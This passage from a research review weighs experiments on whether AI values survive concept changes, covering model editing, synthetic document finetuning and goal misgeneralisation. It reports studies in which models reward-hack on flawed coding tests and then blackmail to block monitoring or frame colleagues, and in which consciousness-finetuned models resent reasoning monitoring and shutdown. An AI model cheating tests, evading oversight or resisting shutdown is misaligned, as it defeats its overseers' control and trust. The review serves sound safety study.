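In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) applied these editing methods to moral judgments. Instead of a fact, they edited a triple of an action, a verb and a judgment. For example, they changed "Confessing to a mistake demonstrates accountability" to "Confessing to a mistake demonstrates self-incrimination". They used GPT-4 to write triples for four ethical frameworks: deontology (rules), care ethics (relationships and people's needs), virtue ethics (character) and utilitarianism (consequences for everyone's well-being). Each framework has 30 broad actions and 300 more specific ones.

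The 2024 experiments compared ROME with four other methods on GPT2-XL, a small model from 2019. The first was ordinary finetuning of a single layer. The second, LoRA, trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights alone. SERAC sends any input that matches an edit to a second model, and IKE puts examples of the edit in the prompt. SERAC and IKE leave the original network intact, so their success can't show that anything inside it changed.

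The table gives average scores for the specific actions. The last column shows the average change in a word's probability in sentences about other actions, where the old judgment should still apply.

| Method | New judgment in the edited sentence | Action reworded | Verb reworded | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.0005 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.0009 |
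| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.0004 |
| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.0000 |
| IKE | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.0027 |

ROME's scores follow from how it works. GPT2-XL processes text from left to right and the action comes first, so rewording the verb doesn't change the key. Rewording the action produces a different key, which receives only part of the edit. In a smaller test on the broad actions, ROME scored 0.30 for reworded actions in GPT2-XL and still only 0.47 in the larger Llama-2-7b.

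A judgment that usually disappears when someone rewords the description of the action hardly counts as a learned value. The scores also don't show whether the model returned to its old judgment or produced something unrelated. Only a return to the old judgment would suggest that an older value had survived the edit.

LoRA's edits generalised much better. Ripa and Davies suggest this may be because a network stores moral judgments more diffusely than facts. But they didn't use the same five methods to edit facts, so the difference may be due to the methods.

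The tiny side effects are not fully reassuring, because the measure can understate the loss of a judgment. The first measure gave every method the same score, so Ripa and Davies switched to the absolute change in probability. If a model gave "dishonesty" a probability of 0.001 before the edit and 0 afterwards, it would lose that judgment completely but score only 0.001. They acknowledge that their test of side effects was limited.

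They did check whether GPT2-XL assigned the old judgments a higher probability than the new ones before the edits. The difference was clear for utilitarianism and slight for deontology, but for care ethics and virtue ethics the old and new judgments were about equally likely. So for half of the dataset, there is little sign that the model held the judgment that the edit was meant to overturn. In some pairs, the old and new judgments don't even conflict. One edit replaces "biodiversity" with "tourism" as the thing that funding wildlife conservation protects, but the funding could easily protect both.

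### From judgments to choices

An edit to a judgment matters more if it changes what a model chooses. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this on nine open-weight models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with seven or eight billion weights, and 20 proprietary ones, including Claude 3.7, GPT-4o and o3. In 201 of the benchmark's 1,001 moral scenarios, the edit targeted the model's choice of action, such as whether a student would give group mates credit for their work. In the other 800, it targeted a judgment about an action. The researchers designed some edits to produce the better answer and others to produce the worse one.

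Edits to the weights were highly effective in both directions. Judgments about justice and virtue were easiest to edit, and judgments based on duties were harder. The researchers couldn't change the proprietary models' weights, so they put instructions in the prompt. These worked better when they encouraged good behaviour, and newer models such as Claude 3.7 and o3 resisted harmful instructions better than Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o did. But resistance to an instruction doesn't show that a model's values would survive a change to its weights.

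The most important finding is that a single harmful edit could worsen the models' answers across several sets of moral questions, including some about quite different situations. Damage to the network is an unlikely explanation, at least for Llama3-8B, the model whose general abilities the researchers report. After harmful ROME edits, its accuracy fell only from 62.2% to 61.8% on general-knowledge questions, and from 85.2% to 84.6% on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Both tests ask for "True" or "False", so they would probably have exposed a general bias towards one of those words.

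The fragile-values camp could cite this as a case where a small change to the weights does wide moral harm and leaves competence intact. But the researchers had searched for a change that would produce a bad answer, so they targeted the value directly, much like putting a minus sign in front of a utility function. The robust-values camp can accept that such attacks work and still expect values to survive a change of concepts that isn't aimed at them. An edit to a morally neutral concept that had the same effect would be stronger evidence against their view.

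A fall in moral accuracy could mean that a value broke or that it reversed. The benchmark's questions have balanced answers, so a model whose moral judgments no longer affected its answers would score about 50%, while one that consistently preferred the worse option would score close to 0%. A score near 0% would be more striking, because the model would still have to distinguish good from bad but use the distinction in reverse.

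The benchmark only tests choices by asking questions about a described situation. Abels and colleagues found that preferences from questionnaires didn't consistently predict play in games, so Huang, Tan and colleagues' results may not carry over to an agent that acts over many steps.

### Whether the consequences follow

An induced ontology shift has to reach everything the model expresses in the affected concepts. Editing facts is an easier way to test whether a change spreads. If an edit makes a model believe that the footballer Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami, the edit should also change the model's answer about which league he plays in, but not about his nationality.

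Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark that tests the consequences of editing a fact in a model. Some questions have answers that follow logically from the edit, some require the model to combine the edit with another fact, some use another name for the subject, and some ask about facts that should stay the same. The researchers counted only successful edits and only questions for which the model already knew the relevant facts. Because of this manipulation check, failures concern the consequences of an edit rather than the edit itself.

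Average accuracy was between 38% and 66%. Edits nearly always carried over to another name for the same subject, but much less reliably to logical consequences. With ROME on GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, which have more facts connected to them. On Llama, asking the model to imagine the new fact, without changing its weights, scored 29 points higher than ROME. In at least 68% of the failures analysed, the models gave a wrong or unrelated answer other than the old one, or declined to answer.

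Newer methods haven't solved the problem. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods on GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, but 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same also changed. The paper's own method plans the changes to related facts together and improves both measures by at least 7%.

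ROME changed 65.9% of the facts it should have left alone in this test but had almost no measured side effects in CounterMoral. The two tests used different models, but much of the gap is probably due to how they measure side effects, because this test counts changed answers while CounterMoral measures shifts in the probability of one word.

Huang, Liu and colleagues also found more unwanted changes when the edited key was close to the keys of facts that should stay the same, as expected from the term a·k′. This is only a correlation, but it fits the mechanism-based view's claim that overlap matters more than the size of a change. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) likewise proposes that correlations between internal representations are the main source of ripple effects.

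In an experiment on ontology shift, checking that a model reproduces the edited sentence is therefore a poor test of whether its ontology has changed. Suppose an edit always installs its target sentence, and each consequence follows with a probability of 0.625. If the consequences were independent, only 9.5% of edits would get all five of five tested consequences right. A river-basin system edited in this way might describe some water as flow and other water as lakes, with no consistent model of either. If it then stopped protecting lakes, the fragile-values camp could say that the value had lost its referent, and the robust-values camp could say that the system had never acquired a better ontology. Synthetic document finetuning is partly a response to this problem, because the documents can cover many consequences of a claim.

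### Edits that work in the wrong place

To test the mechanism-based view, researchers must find out what a value circuit reads. They often check a candidate location by editing it and seeing whether the behaviour changes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) showed that this test is weaker than it seems.

Causal tracing was used to locate 652 facts in GPT-J. The method first adds noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model can no longer predict the answer. In one example, this lowers the probability of "Seattle" as the Space Needle's city from 92.3% to 0.1%. The method then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and identifies the layers that carry the fact by measuring how much of that probability returns.

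If location matters for editing, ROME should work best in the layers where tracing finds the fact. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But the researchers also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. The erasure result matters most here, because an experimenter might expect a concept's location to be more useful for suppressing it than for adding something new.

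Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers contribute. An edit can therefore control an answer even when the edited layer normally has little to do with producing it.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with truthfulness, which is closer to a value than a building's location is. They used Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between words. They picked the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. A standard activation edit to these heads made the model more truthful, but the same kind of edit to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. They then searched for the best possible edit to each group. With those edits, the random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, and both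 worked about as well as finetuning the whole model.

The chosen heads' apparent advantage in the first comparison came mainly from a weak edit. Wang and Veitch also edited 24 random heads, one at a time. For five of them, editing that head alone worked as well as finetuning the whole model, though none of the five was especially good at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

These figures give a rough idea of how much evidence a successful edit provides. Suppose that exactly one of the 1,024 heads encodes truthfulness, and that the best edit to it always works. If edits also work on about 5 in 24 of the other heads, a successful edit multiplies the odds that a given head is the right one by at most 4.8. That would raise its probability from about 0.1% to 0.5%. For groups of 16 heads, this factor is close to 1.

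These results don't refute the mechanism-based view. A circuit may normally read one representation even if an experimenter can produce the same behaviour by editing many other parts of the model. An edit optimised for the desired behaviour may create a new causal path, so testing the view requires matched edits on and off the value's existing path.

### A maze-solver with a movable target

Turner's team was better placed to find which internal representations a goal depends on, because its network was small and behaved in ways that were easy to see. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), the team studied a network with 3.5 million weights that other researchers had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five area. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes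 went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

In about 5,000 mazes where the network had to choose between the two, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distance measurements predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, and how close the cheese was was one factor. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network had several goals and that the situation determined which one it pursued.

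About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the maze. In 11 of them, high activations marked the position of the cheese. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers replaced the activations in those channels with activations from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the network's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the move changed in only 11%. The second figure is a control for how much the replacement itself disturbs the network.

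They then set one of the 32,768 activations in that layer to a high value. The network often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have had other ways to track the cheese. The edit was less effective for squares far from the route to the top-right corner.

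In the terms of the dispute, this looks more like a belief-mediated change than a retargeting of the network, which is how Mini and colleagues describe it. The edit gives the network a false position for the cheese, and the network goes there for the same reason it went to the real cheese before. Its concept of cheese is unchanged, since the channel still represents where the cheese is.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that an agent of this kind represents more elaborate concepts, including at least two it needs for planning. The agent seems to use them to search through plans, and its plans improve when it has more time to compute. Editing these concepts might separate the two parts of a value that Pope described, coming up with plans and choosing between them.

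### How far the results favour a view

Both camps can accept the main results, mostly because the edits changed a fact or a judgment while the model kept its old concepts.

| Study | What the edit changed | Manipulation check | Fragile-values reading | Robust-values reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripa and Davies | A judgment | Probabilities of the old and new judgments before the edit, then rewordings | A small edit can overturn a moral judgment | The edit changed a choice of words |
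| Huang, Tan and colleagues | A judgment or a choice | Success in the edited scenario | One bad edit spreads widely | The edit attacked the value directly |
| Cohen and colleagues | A fact | Only edits that took hold counted | A partial change can leave a value without a clear referent | An incoherent edit isn't a new ontology |
| Mini and colleagues | The represented position of an object | Replacements with the object in the same place | The network had also learned to value a correlate | The network still pursued the object |

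The maze experiment favours the mechanism-based view over the idea that a network spreads its values so thinly that no small set of activations controls them. As a rough guess, a successful one-activation edit might have had a probability of 0.8 under the first view and 0.3 under the second. The likelihood ratio would then be about 2.7, which would move a reader from even odds to 73% in favour of the mechanism-based view. This estimate applies to small maze-solving networks. The ratio should be closer to 1 for language models, since Wang and Veitch could control truthfulness from so many places.

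The experiment does little to separate the two camps. Both should expect a network that values cheese to go where its activations mark the cheese. The network's attraction to the corner, a correlate of the cheese, seems to favor the fragile-values camp, but the network had this attraction before anyone edited it, and shard theorists such as Turner also expect such mixtures of goals.

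## What retraining experiments have shown

Retraining data can include the consequences of a changed fact, which an edit to that fact alone often fails to produce. But the results of retraining are harder to interpret because more of the network may change.

### How documents install a belief

In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues used a four-step procedure called synthetic document finetuning (SDF) to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight chat model. They implanted each claim in a separate copy of the model.

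1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world where the claim is true. It includes background, supporting reasoning and consequences. If gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, for example, the description can settle whether a year on Earth is still the same length.
2. Have a language model list kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks. It then proposes specific documents of each kind, writes them and revises them.
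3. Put a short tag at the start of each document and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the finetuned model tends to bring up the claim in answer to unrelated questions.
4. Finetune the chat model on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages by making it predict the next word, as it did in its original training.

The synthetic documents for one claim contain about 20 million tokens (words or parts of words) and cost about $80 to generate with Haiku 3.5, a small Anthropic model.

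Variety in the documents mattered more than realism. When Slocum and colleagues generated the same number of documents from fewer distinct prompts, the models did about as well on direct questions about the claim but applied it less often in related tasks. Attributing the documents to well-known institutions made no clear difference. Stating the claim plainly and keeping the documents consistent with the description helped a lot.

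### How deep the beliefs go

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as how much an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary training. They look for this in the model's work, its responses to challenges and its activations.

One copy learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether it used this claim without being asked about it, the researchers had it write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They challenged the copies by telling them they had just been finetuned on something false, by asking them to find the error in a text that stated the claim, and by having another model argue against the claim for four turns. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to distinguish true statements from false ones, and checked how it classified the implanted claim.

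SDF did well on all of these tests for most claims. Models given a claim in a persuasive prompt used it in their work but often abandoned it in debate. AlphaEdit, a recent method for editing weights directly, often installed one aspect of a claim without producing a coherent belief. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, up to 1,200 tokens of critical thinking hardly weakened the implanted beliefs.

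In a stricter test, the researchers checked whether anything in the activations still distinguished the false claims. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and added 20 claims they hadn't implanted. They trained probes on 59 of the 60 claims and tested them on the one left out. The results depended on how plausible the false claim was.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Result of SDF |
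|---|---|---|
| An event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Withstood challenges; the stricter probes detected none |
| An earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Withstood challenges; the probes missed three of five |
| A subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly withstood challenges; the probes detected it |
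| A blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way when challenged; the probes detected it |

A detectable difference doesn't prove disbelief, because the probes may have picked up on word choice. The synthetic documents contain more words that express surprise than ordinary web pages do.

The probability that the model gave the false answer before training was a good predictor of success, explaining about 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. Training only partly succeeded for the copy that learned the inverse cube law. This copy used the law to solve physics problems, and the law affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it could identify the law as false.

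None of these tests measured a value, so the fragile-values and robust-values camps should have assigned the same probabilities to the results. A supporter of the co-adaptation view could say that the gravity copy had two theories and used them in different situations, while a critic could say that its beliefs were just inconsistent. Both descriptions fit the results, but neither predicted which situations would bring out which law.

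### Why ontology shifts may be the hardest to install

A change in basic concepts would conflict with even more of what a model has read than a false inverse cube law of gravity does. If less plausible changes are harder to implant here too, the shifts that matter most to the dispute will be the hardest to induce. This is an extrapolation, because the inverse cube law keeps the familiar concepts of mass, force and distance. Slocum and colleagues also warn that they tested isolated factual beliefs, while some applications would need to implant large systems of connected beliefs or beliefs about what is right.

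A new ontology can be plausible. The description of the river basin as flow is accurate, but a language model has probably already learned those concepts. This leaves experimenters with a dilemma, because a model will readily accept concepts it has already learned, while many of those it hasn't will conflict with what it has learned.

Experimenters could avoid this by choosing a subject the model knows almost nothing about, such as an invented ecosystem, where new concepts would have little to override. But the model wouldn't have any values about that ecosystem either, so they would first have to train a value using the old concepts and then shift those concepts.

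If an SDF experiment uses a blatantly implausible ontology, there could easily be a 50% chance that the model didn't adopt it, and a surviving value would then be weak evidence.

Being able to switch an ontology on and off in the same network would help experimenters. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a step towards this, a version of SDF that trains a model to believe any claims in a marked part of its prompt. The resulting beliefs were stronger than those from an ordinary prompt, but they gave way under repeated argument more often than those from standard SDF. For now, the method therefore seems to work best when nobody challenges the belief.

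SDF can also disturb values without changing any concept they depend on. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) cites research by Tan and colleagues and by McDougall and colleagues in which the method damaged models' capabilities and made their preferences less coherent. The unrelated documents used to train the control copy should therefore be synthetic too, so that training damages it in the same way.

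### Broad changes without new facts

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues finetuned a model to write insecure code without telling users about the flaws. The model then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. The finetuning changed the model's conduct across many subjects without supplying any new facts about the world, let alone a new ontology.

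Suppose the river-basin system stops protecting lakes after it is finetuned on documents that describe water as flow. The new concepts may be responsible, or the system may have learned a careless attitude from engineers in those documents who didn't mind flooding villages. A control copy finetuned on cookery articles can't distinguish these explanations. The experimenter also needs a copy finetuned on documents in which equally careless engineers still talk about lakes. If that copy stops protecting lakes to the same extent as the original system, the attitude is the more likely cause.

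*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports several such comparisons in a study of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a task to earn reward without doing what was intended. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. A model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into the code. Models that learned to cheat also behaved worse in other evaluations, including one where a model could blackmail someone to block a new monitoring system and another where it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Copies trained on a version of the problems without these loopholes showed no such increase in misconduct.

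A known remedy is inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, this kept the cheating from spreading into other misconduct, but they report that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

Jose and Stastny then tested whether a belief could have the same effect as the prompt. They finetuned the model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. This instilled the belief, judging by behavioural tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues. The model endorsed the idea in related tasks, defended it in debate and judged its own cheating more favourably.

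The belief didn't prevent the misconduct. After the same training on coding problems, the four copies that had read the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five copies that had learned to cheat without them. If the documents had no effect, all four would score higher than all five by chance only about 0.8% of the time (1 in 126). The documents had made the model somewhat more likely to misbehave in the monitoring scenario before it learned to cheat, but the difference remained when Jose and Stastny left that scenario out.

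In a positive control, the documents linked reward hacking to specific ethical stances, and models that later learned to cheat adopted those stances. The documents could create a new association, but they did not override the existing one between cheating and other misconduct.

This exposes a weakness in manipulation checks, because a model may use a new belief in conversation, and even defend it under pressure, while the old association still determines what it learns next. To test for this, an experimenter could briefly train the model on examples that support different lessons under the old and new ontologies, then see which one it learns.

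The mechanism-based view can naturally explain the result by saying that later training acted on representations the documents hadn't changed. The robust-values camp can say that an association with broad support survived a contrary belief. The fragile-values camp can say that an attempt to make a model safer by changing its beliefs made it worse, and it should have thought this kind of unwelcome surprise more likely than the robust-values camp did. As a rough guess, the fragile-values camp might have given it a probability of 0.5 and the robust-values camp 0.35, which would move a reader from even odds to 59% in favour of fragility. But the experiment changed an attitude towards a familiar concept, so even this small update has little bearing on ontology shift.

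Jose and Stastny also cite a 2026 study by Korbak and colleagues that bears on co-adaptation. Korbak and colleagues tested training models for aligned behaviour after their original training and before their chat training, and found that the effects often didn't survive later stages. This is only mild evidence against Pope, because he suggested training values throughout the prediction stage, which is a longer and earlier intervention.

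### Models that claim to be conscious

Teaching a model that it is conscious comes closer to an ontology shift, because it may change what kind of thing the model represents itself as. If Yudkowsky is right about reflective concepts, such a change should be especially likely to affect values that depend on them.

*When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026) describes the most relevant experiment, *The Consciousness Cluster* (2026) by James Chua, Jan Betley, Samuel Marks and Owain Evans. Chua and colleagues finetuned models on text containing claims of consciousness. The models then expressed several preferences that weren't explicit in that text. They expressed dislike of having their reasoning monitored, sadness about being shut down, and a desire for lasting memory and autonomy, and they claimed to deserve moral consideration. The shift was largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in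 the open-weight models Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1. The models that claimed to be conscious still remained cooperative and helpful in practical tasks.

The robust-values camp can treat this as a belief-mediated change. If a model already cares about the interests of conscious beings and comes to believe that it is one, its old values give it a reason to object to being shut down. The fragile-values camp can reply that a narrow change in how a model describes itself produced a whole set of unintended preferences. Neither camp had clearly predicted a different outcome, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1.

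The experiment could have been more informative if the experimenters had asked the model, before finetuning, how much it matters whether some other AI, stipulated to be conscious, is shut down or loses its memory. If the answers predicted the preferences that the finetuned model later expressed about itself, the robust-values camp would have good evidence that only a belief had changed. The experimenters would also need to test whether the model acts on those preferences when doing so would hurt its performance on the task, because a stated preference that never affects a choice isn't a learned value in the sense used here.

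Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, obtained similar claims from models by changing their activations instead of retraining them. They used two versions of Gemma 2 and one of Llama 3, all with nine billion weights or fewer. In one condition, they removed the direction that normally leads a model to refuse harmful requests. In another, they added a direction associated with agreement that the model is conscious. The models then rated to what extent various things have minds, on a scale from 0 to 10. The last column gives the average ratings of 500 people.

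| What the model rated | No change | Refusal direction removed | Consciousness direction added | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 | — |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Natural things other than animals | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 | — |

Adding the consciousness direction also changed answers on subjects other than minds. It raised scores for belief in God from 4.58 to 5.01 on a six-point scale. On 95 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, it brought the models' answers closer to people's in all five areas tested, including religion, happiness and moral values. Performance on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs didn't change significantly.

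Kim and colleagues describe this as a restoration of human beliefs and values, but the study's mind ratings support that only for animals. People and the unmodified models rate technology almost identically, while the models with the added direction rate it about five points higher. Those models' ratings all fall between 6.8 and 7.5, so they barely distinguish a person from a machine. The added direction may have given the models a view on which nearly everything has a mind, or it may push most answers towards 7. The rating for humans stayed stable, but it was already 7, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

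Questions about physical properties, such as durability, could serve as a control. Kim and colleagues used them this way when they compared directions inside Llama. If the steered model also rated everything 7 for durability, the change would have little to do with minds.

The fragile-values camp can cite the survey answers as a sign that a model's concept of itself is tied to its views on religion and morality. The robust-values camp can reply that a temporary push changed some questionnaire answers in small models. Supporters of the mechanism-based view expect a change to spread to whatever uses overlapping representations, and the consciousness direction did overlap somewhat with the direction for attributing minds. But they didn't predict which survey answers would change. Both the fragile-values and robust-values camps can accept the overlap, so the result hardly separates them.

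### What self-descriptions leave unchanged

Ishikawa and colleagues trained five models with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights. They wrote 100 questions about subjects such as fear of death, the wish to continue existing and independent will, and used 90 of them for training. Each model answered each question several times, an unmodified copy of the same model graded how human the answers sounded, and training reinforced the highest-graded ones.

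The training directly rewarded expressions of self-preservation, so a model's later claim that it fears death can't count as an unexpected preference, whereas in Chua and colleagues' study it could. Ishikawa and colleagues focused on whether a model that talks this way becomes less useful, rather than on its preferences.

The researchers also trained a second set of copies with the reward reversed, so that more human-like answers earned less. They did this to separate the effects of the training's content from the damage that any finetuning can do. Each pair of copies began with the same added weights, and the researchers repeated the procedure with five seeds. Most differences within pairs were small. On a test of common misconceptions, the copies rewarded for human-like answers scored 0.5 to 1.9 points lower in all five models. Their accuracy was 0.2 to 1.6 points higher on a test that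 included misleading opinions from users.

Reversing the reward is a clever control, but it doesn't show which kind of training caused a difference between the two copies. A one-point gap could mean that human-like training made the model less truthful, that machine-like training made it more truthful, or both. To separate these effects, an experiment on values would also need a copy with neutral training.

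These results don't favour either camp, because the benchmarks don't measure values. They do show that a model's description of itself can change a lot while its other abilities hardly change. So if such a model also made different choices, general damage to its abilities would be a poor explanation.

### A new ontology or a new character?

Language models can play characters, and their original training data contain many stories about conscious machines that fear being switched off. Finetuning a model to claim consciousness may simply bring out that character. The preferences that Chua and colleagues found were absent from the finetuning text, but they probably appeared in the original training data.

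Ishikawa and colleagues asked a human-like copy of Qwen3-4B whether it felt anxious about the end of its existence. It said yes and added that awareness of mortality "is a fundamental part of being human". Yet when they asked the trained models whether they were human, the models said that they were AI. A model with a coherent new concept of itself should have answered the two questions consistently. The answer about mortality reads more like a familiar first-person passage about human life, though a single answer is only an illustration.

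*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses the same problem in research on deception. If a prompt leads a model to say something false, the model may be trying to deceive, playing a deceptive character or stating what the prompt has led it to believe. Finetuning a model to be deceptive doesn't solve this, because researchers still have to work out what the model believes and why it acts as it does. Smith and colleagues think these questions may not have definite answers for current models.

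They recommend changing the circumstances to see whether the behaviour changes too. In their example, a dog whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out and plays. It may understand that it is misleading its owner, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining when the owner is obviously sceptical, the second explanation becomes more likely.

If a model claims to be conscious and expresses sadness about being shut down, an experimenter could tell it that the shutdown will last one second and leave its memory intact. If it expresses the same sadness, it is probably repeating a learned response. If the sadness fades, the response depends on what the model believes about shutdown. But a model playing a character well would also express relief, so this test can't distinguish a model playing a character from one whose beliefs have changed.

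*Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that characters can carry preferences. The researchers invented characters that each had two unrelated traits. One, Ducky, explains science in the style of a rubber duck and discourages people from having friends. Another loves owls and acacia trees, and a third is interested in quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity.

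The researchers finetuned Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B on 1,000 documents about a character with two traits, mixed with ordinary web text. They then finetuned the models on 1,000 questions and answers that displayed only one of the traits. After both stages, the other trait appeared in 23% to 93% of responses to relevant questions. For example, models whose questions and answers only showed science being explained like a rubber duck also encouraged users to let their friendships lapse. Neither stage alone produced this effect, and the rate after training on just the documents was 0%.

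Hahm and colleagues tested whether the second stage had to match the character. When they trained Qwen on a similar trait that the documents didn't mention, such as an interest in chemistry instead of quantum mechanics, the hidden trait appeared in at most 10% of responses, compared with 49% to 93% for the matching trait. Prompting for the matching trait, without a second round of finetuning, also brought out the hidden trait in about half of responses.

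The associations could also form chains. The researchers added documents about a different character, who discouraged friendships and recommended whisky. Training on the rubber-duck style alone then led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of responses to relevant questions, although no document had paired ducks with whisky.

Loving owls doesn't imply loving acacia trees, so these preferences didn't follow from a new belief about the world, and the model didn't need a new ontology to acquire them. This makes a change of character a more plausible explanation of Chua and colleagues' results, because conscious machines and the fear of shutdown don't need to appear in the same text. It doesn't prove that explanation, since a preference for continued existence does follow fairly naturally from the belief that one is conscious. Inference and association could both contribute.

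Invented characters could help distinguish the two explanations. An experimenter could finetune a model on documents about conscious machines that are indifferent to shutdown and fond of acacia trees, then train it to claim consciousness. If the model starts to praise acacias and doesn't mind being shut down, association is the better explanation. If it objects to shutdown despite the documents, either its older values or the older stories could be responsible, and its answers about other conscious AIs before training would help show which.

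The 0% figure after training on the documents alone matters for any retraining experiment, because someone who measured a model's values at that point would have found no change and might have counted this as robustness. A harmless-looking round of finetuning would then have revealed the new trait. People who think learned values are fragile can say that the stability was an illusion, while people who think they are robust can say that the models learned about a character and were later trained to act like it. Both explanations fit the result, and both sides could have given it about the same probability in advance, because the documents introduced a character without replacing any of the model's concepts.

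## What changed environments and contexts have shown

Some experimenters keep a system's weights fixed and change what it encounters. They can give it new surroundings, such as a different layout or unfamiliar objects, while its actions keep their usual effects, or they can change the rules so that the same actions have different effects. With a language model, they can also add text to the context, which is everything the model reads before it answers.

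None of these changes guarantees that the system will form new concepts. With fixed weights, it can form them only by learning some other way, such as by keeping notes. New text can supply a complete ontology, but the model may discuss it without using it.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiments changed an agent's surroundings, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses one of them to explain how AI systems acquire unintended goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin gave a reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored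 the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new surroundings but pursues something that only coincided with reward in training.

An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so its success rate needs a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A policy that moved and jumped to the right at random collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at staying alive. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

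Langosco and colleagues also changed a rule, making the end wall permeable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or just heading right. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going. Its network has an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward and helps to train the actor. The critic's estimates, however, were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. The actor and critic had learned different correlates of the coin, so an experimenter who inferred the agent's values from the critic would have predicted its moves wrongly.

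Both camps can accept these results, because both allow for values that attach to correlates during training. The mechanism-based view is also consistent with them, as it would be with most other outcomes.

Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour was consistent across several seeds, which fits poorly with the fragile-values camp's prediction that copies trained from different seeds will learn different values. The agents made the same mistake, presumably because running right was easier to learn than finding coins. They may have differed in subtler ways, such as whether an agent would stop at the wall, but the main difference that the camp should have expected didn't appear.

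### A goal that was never about the coin

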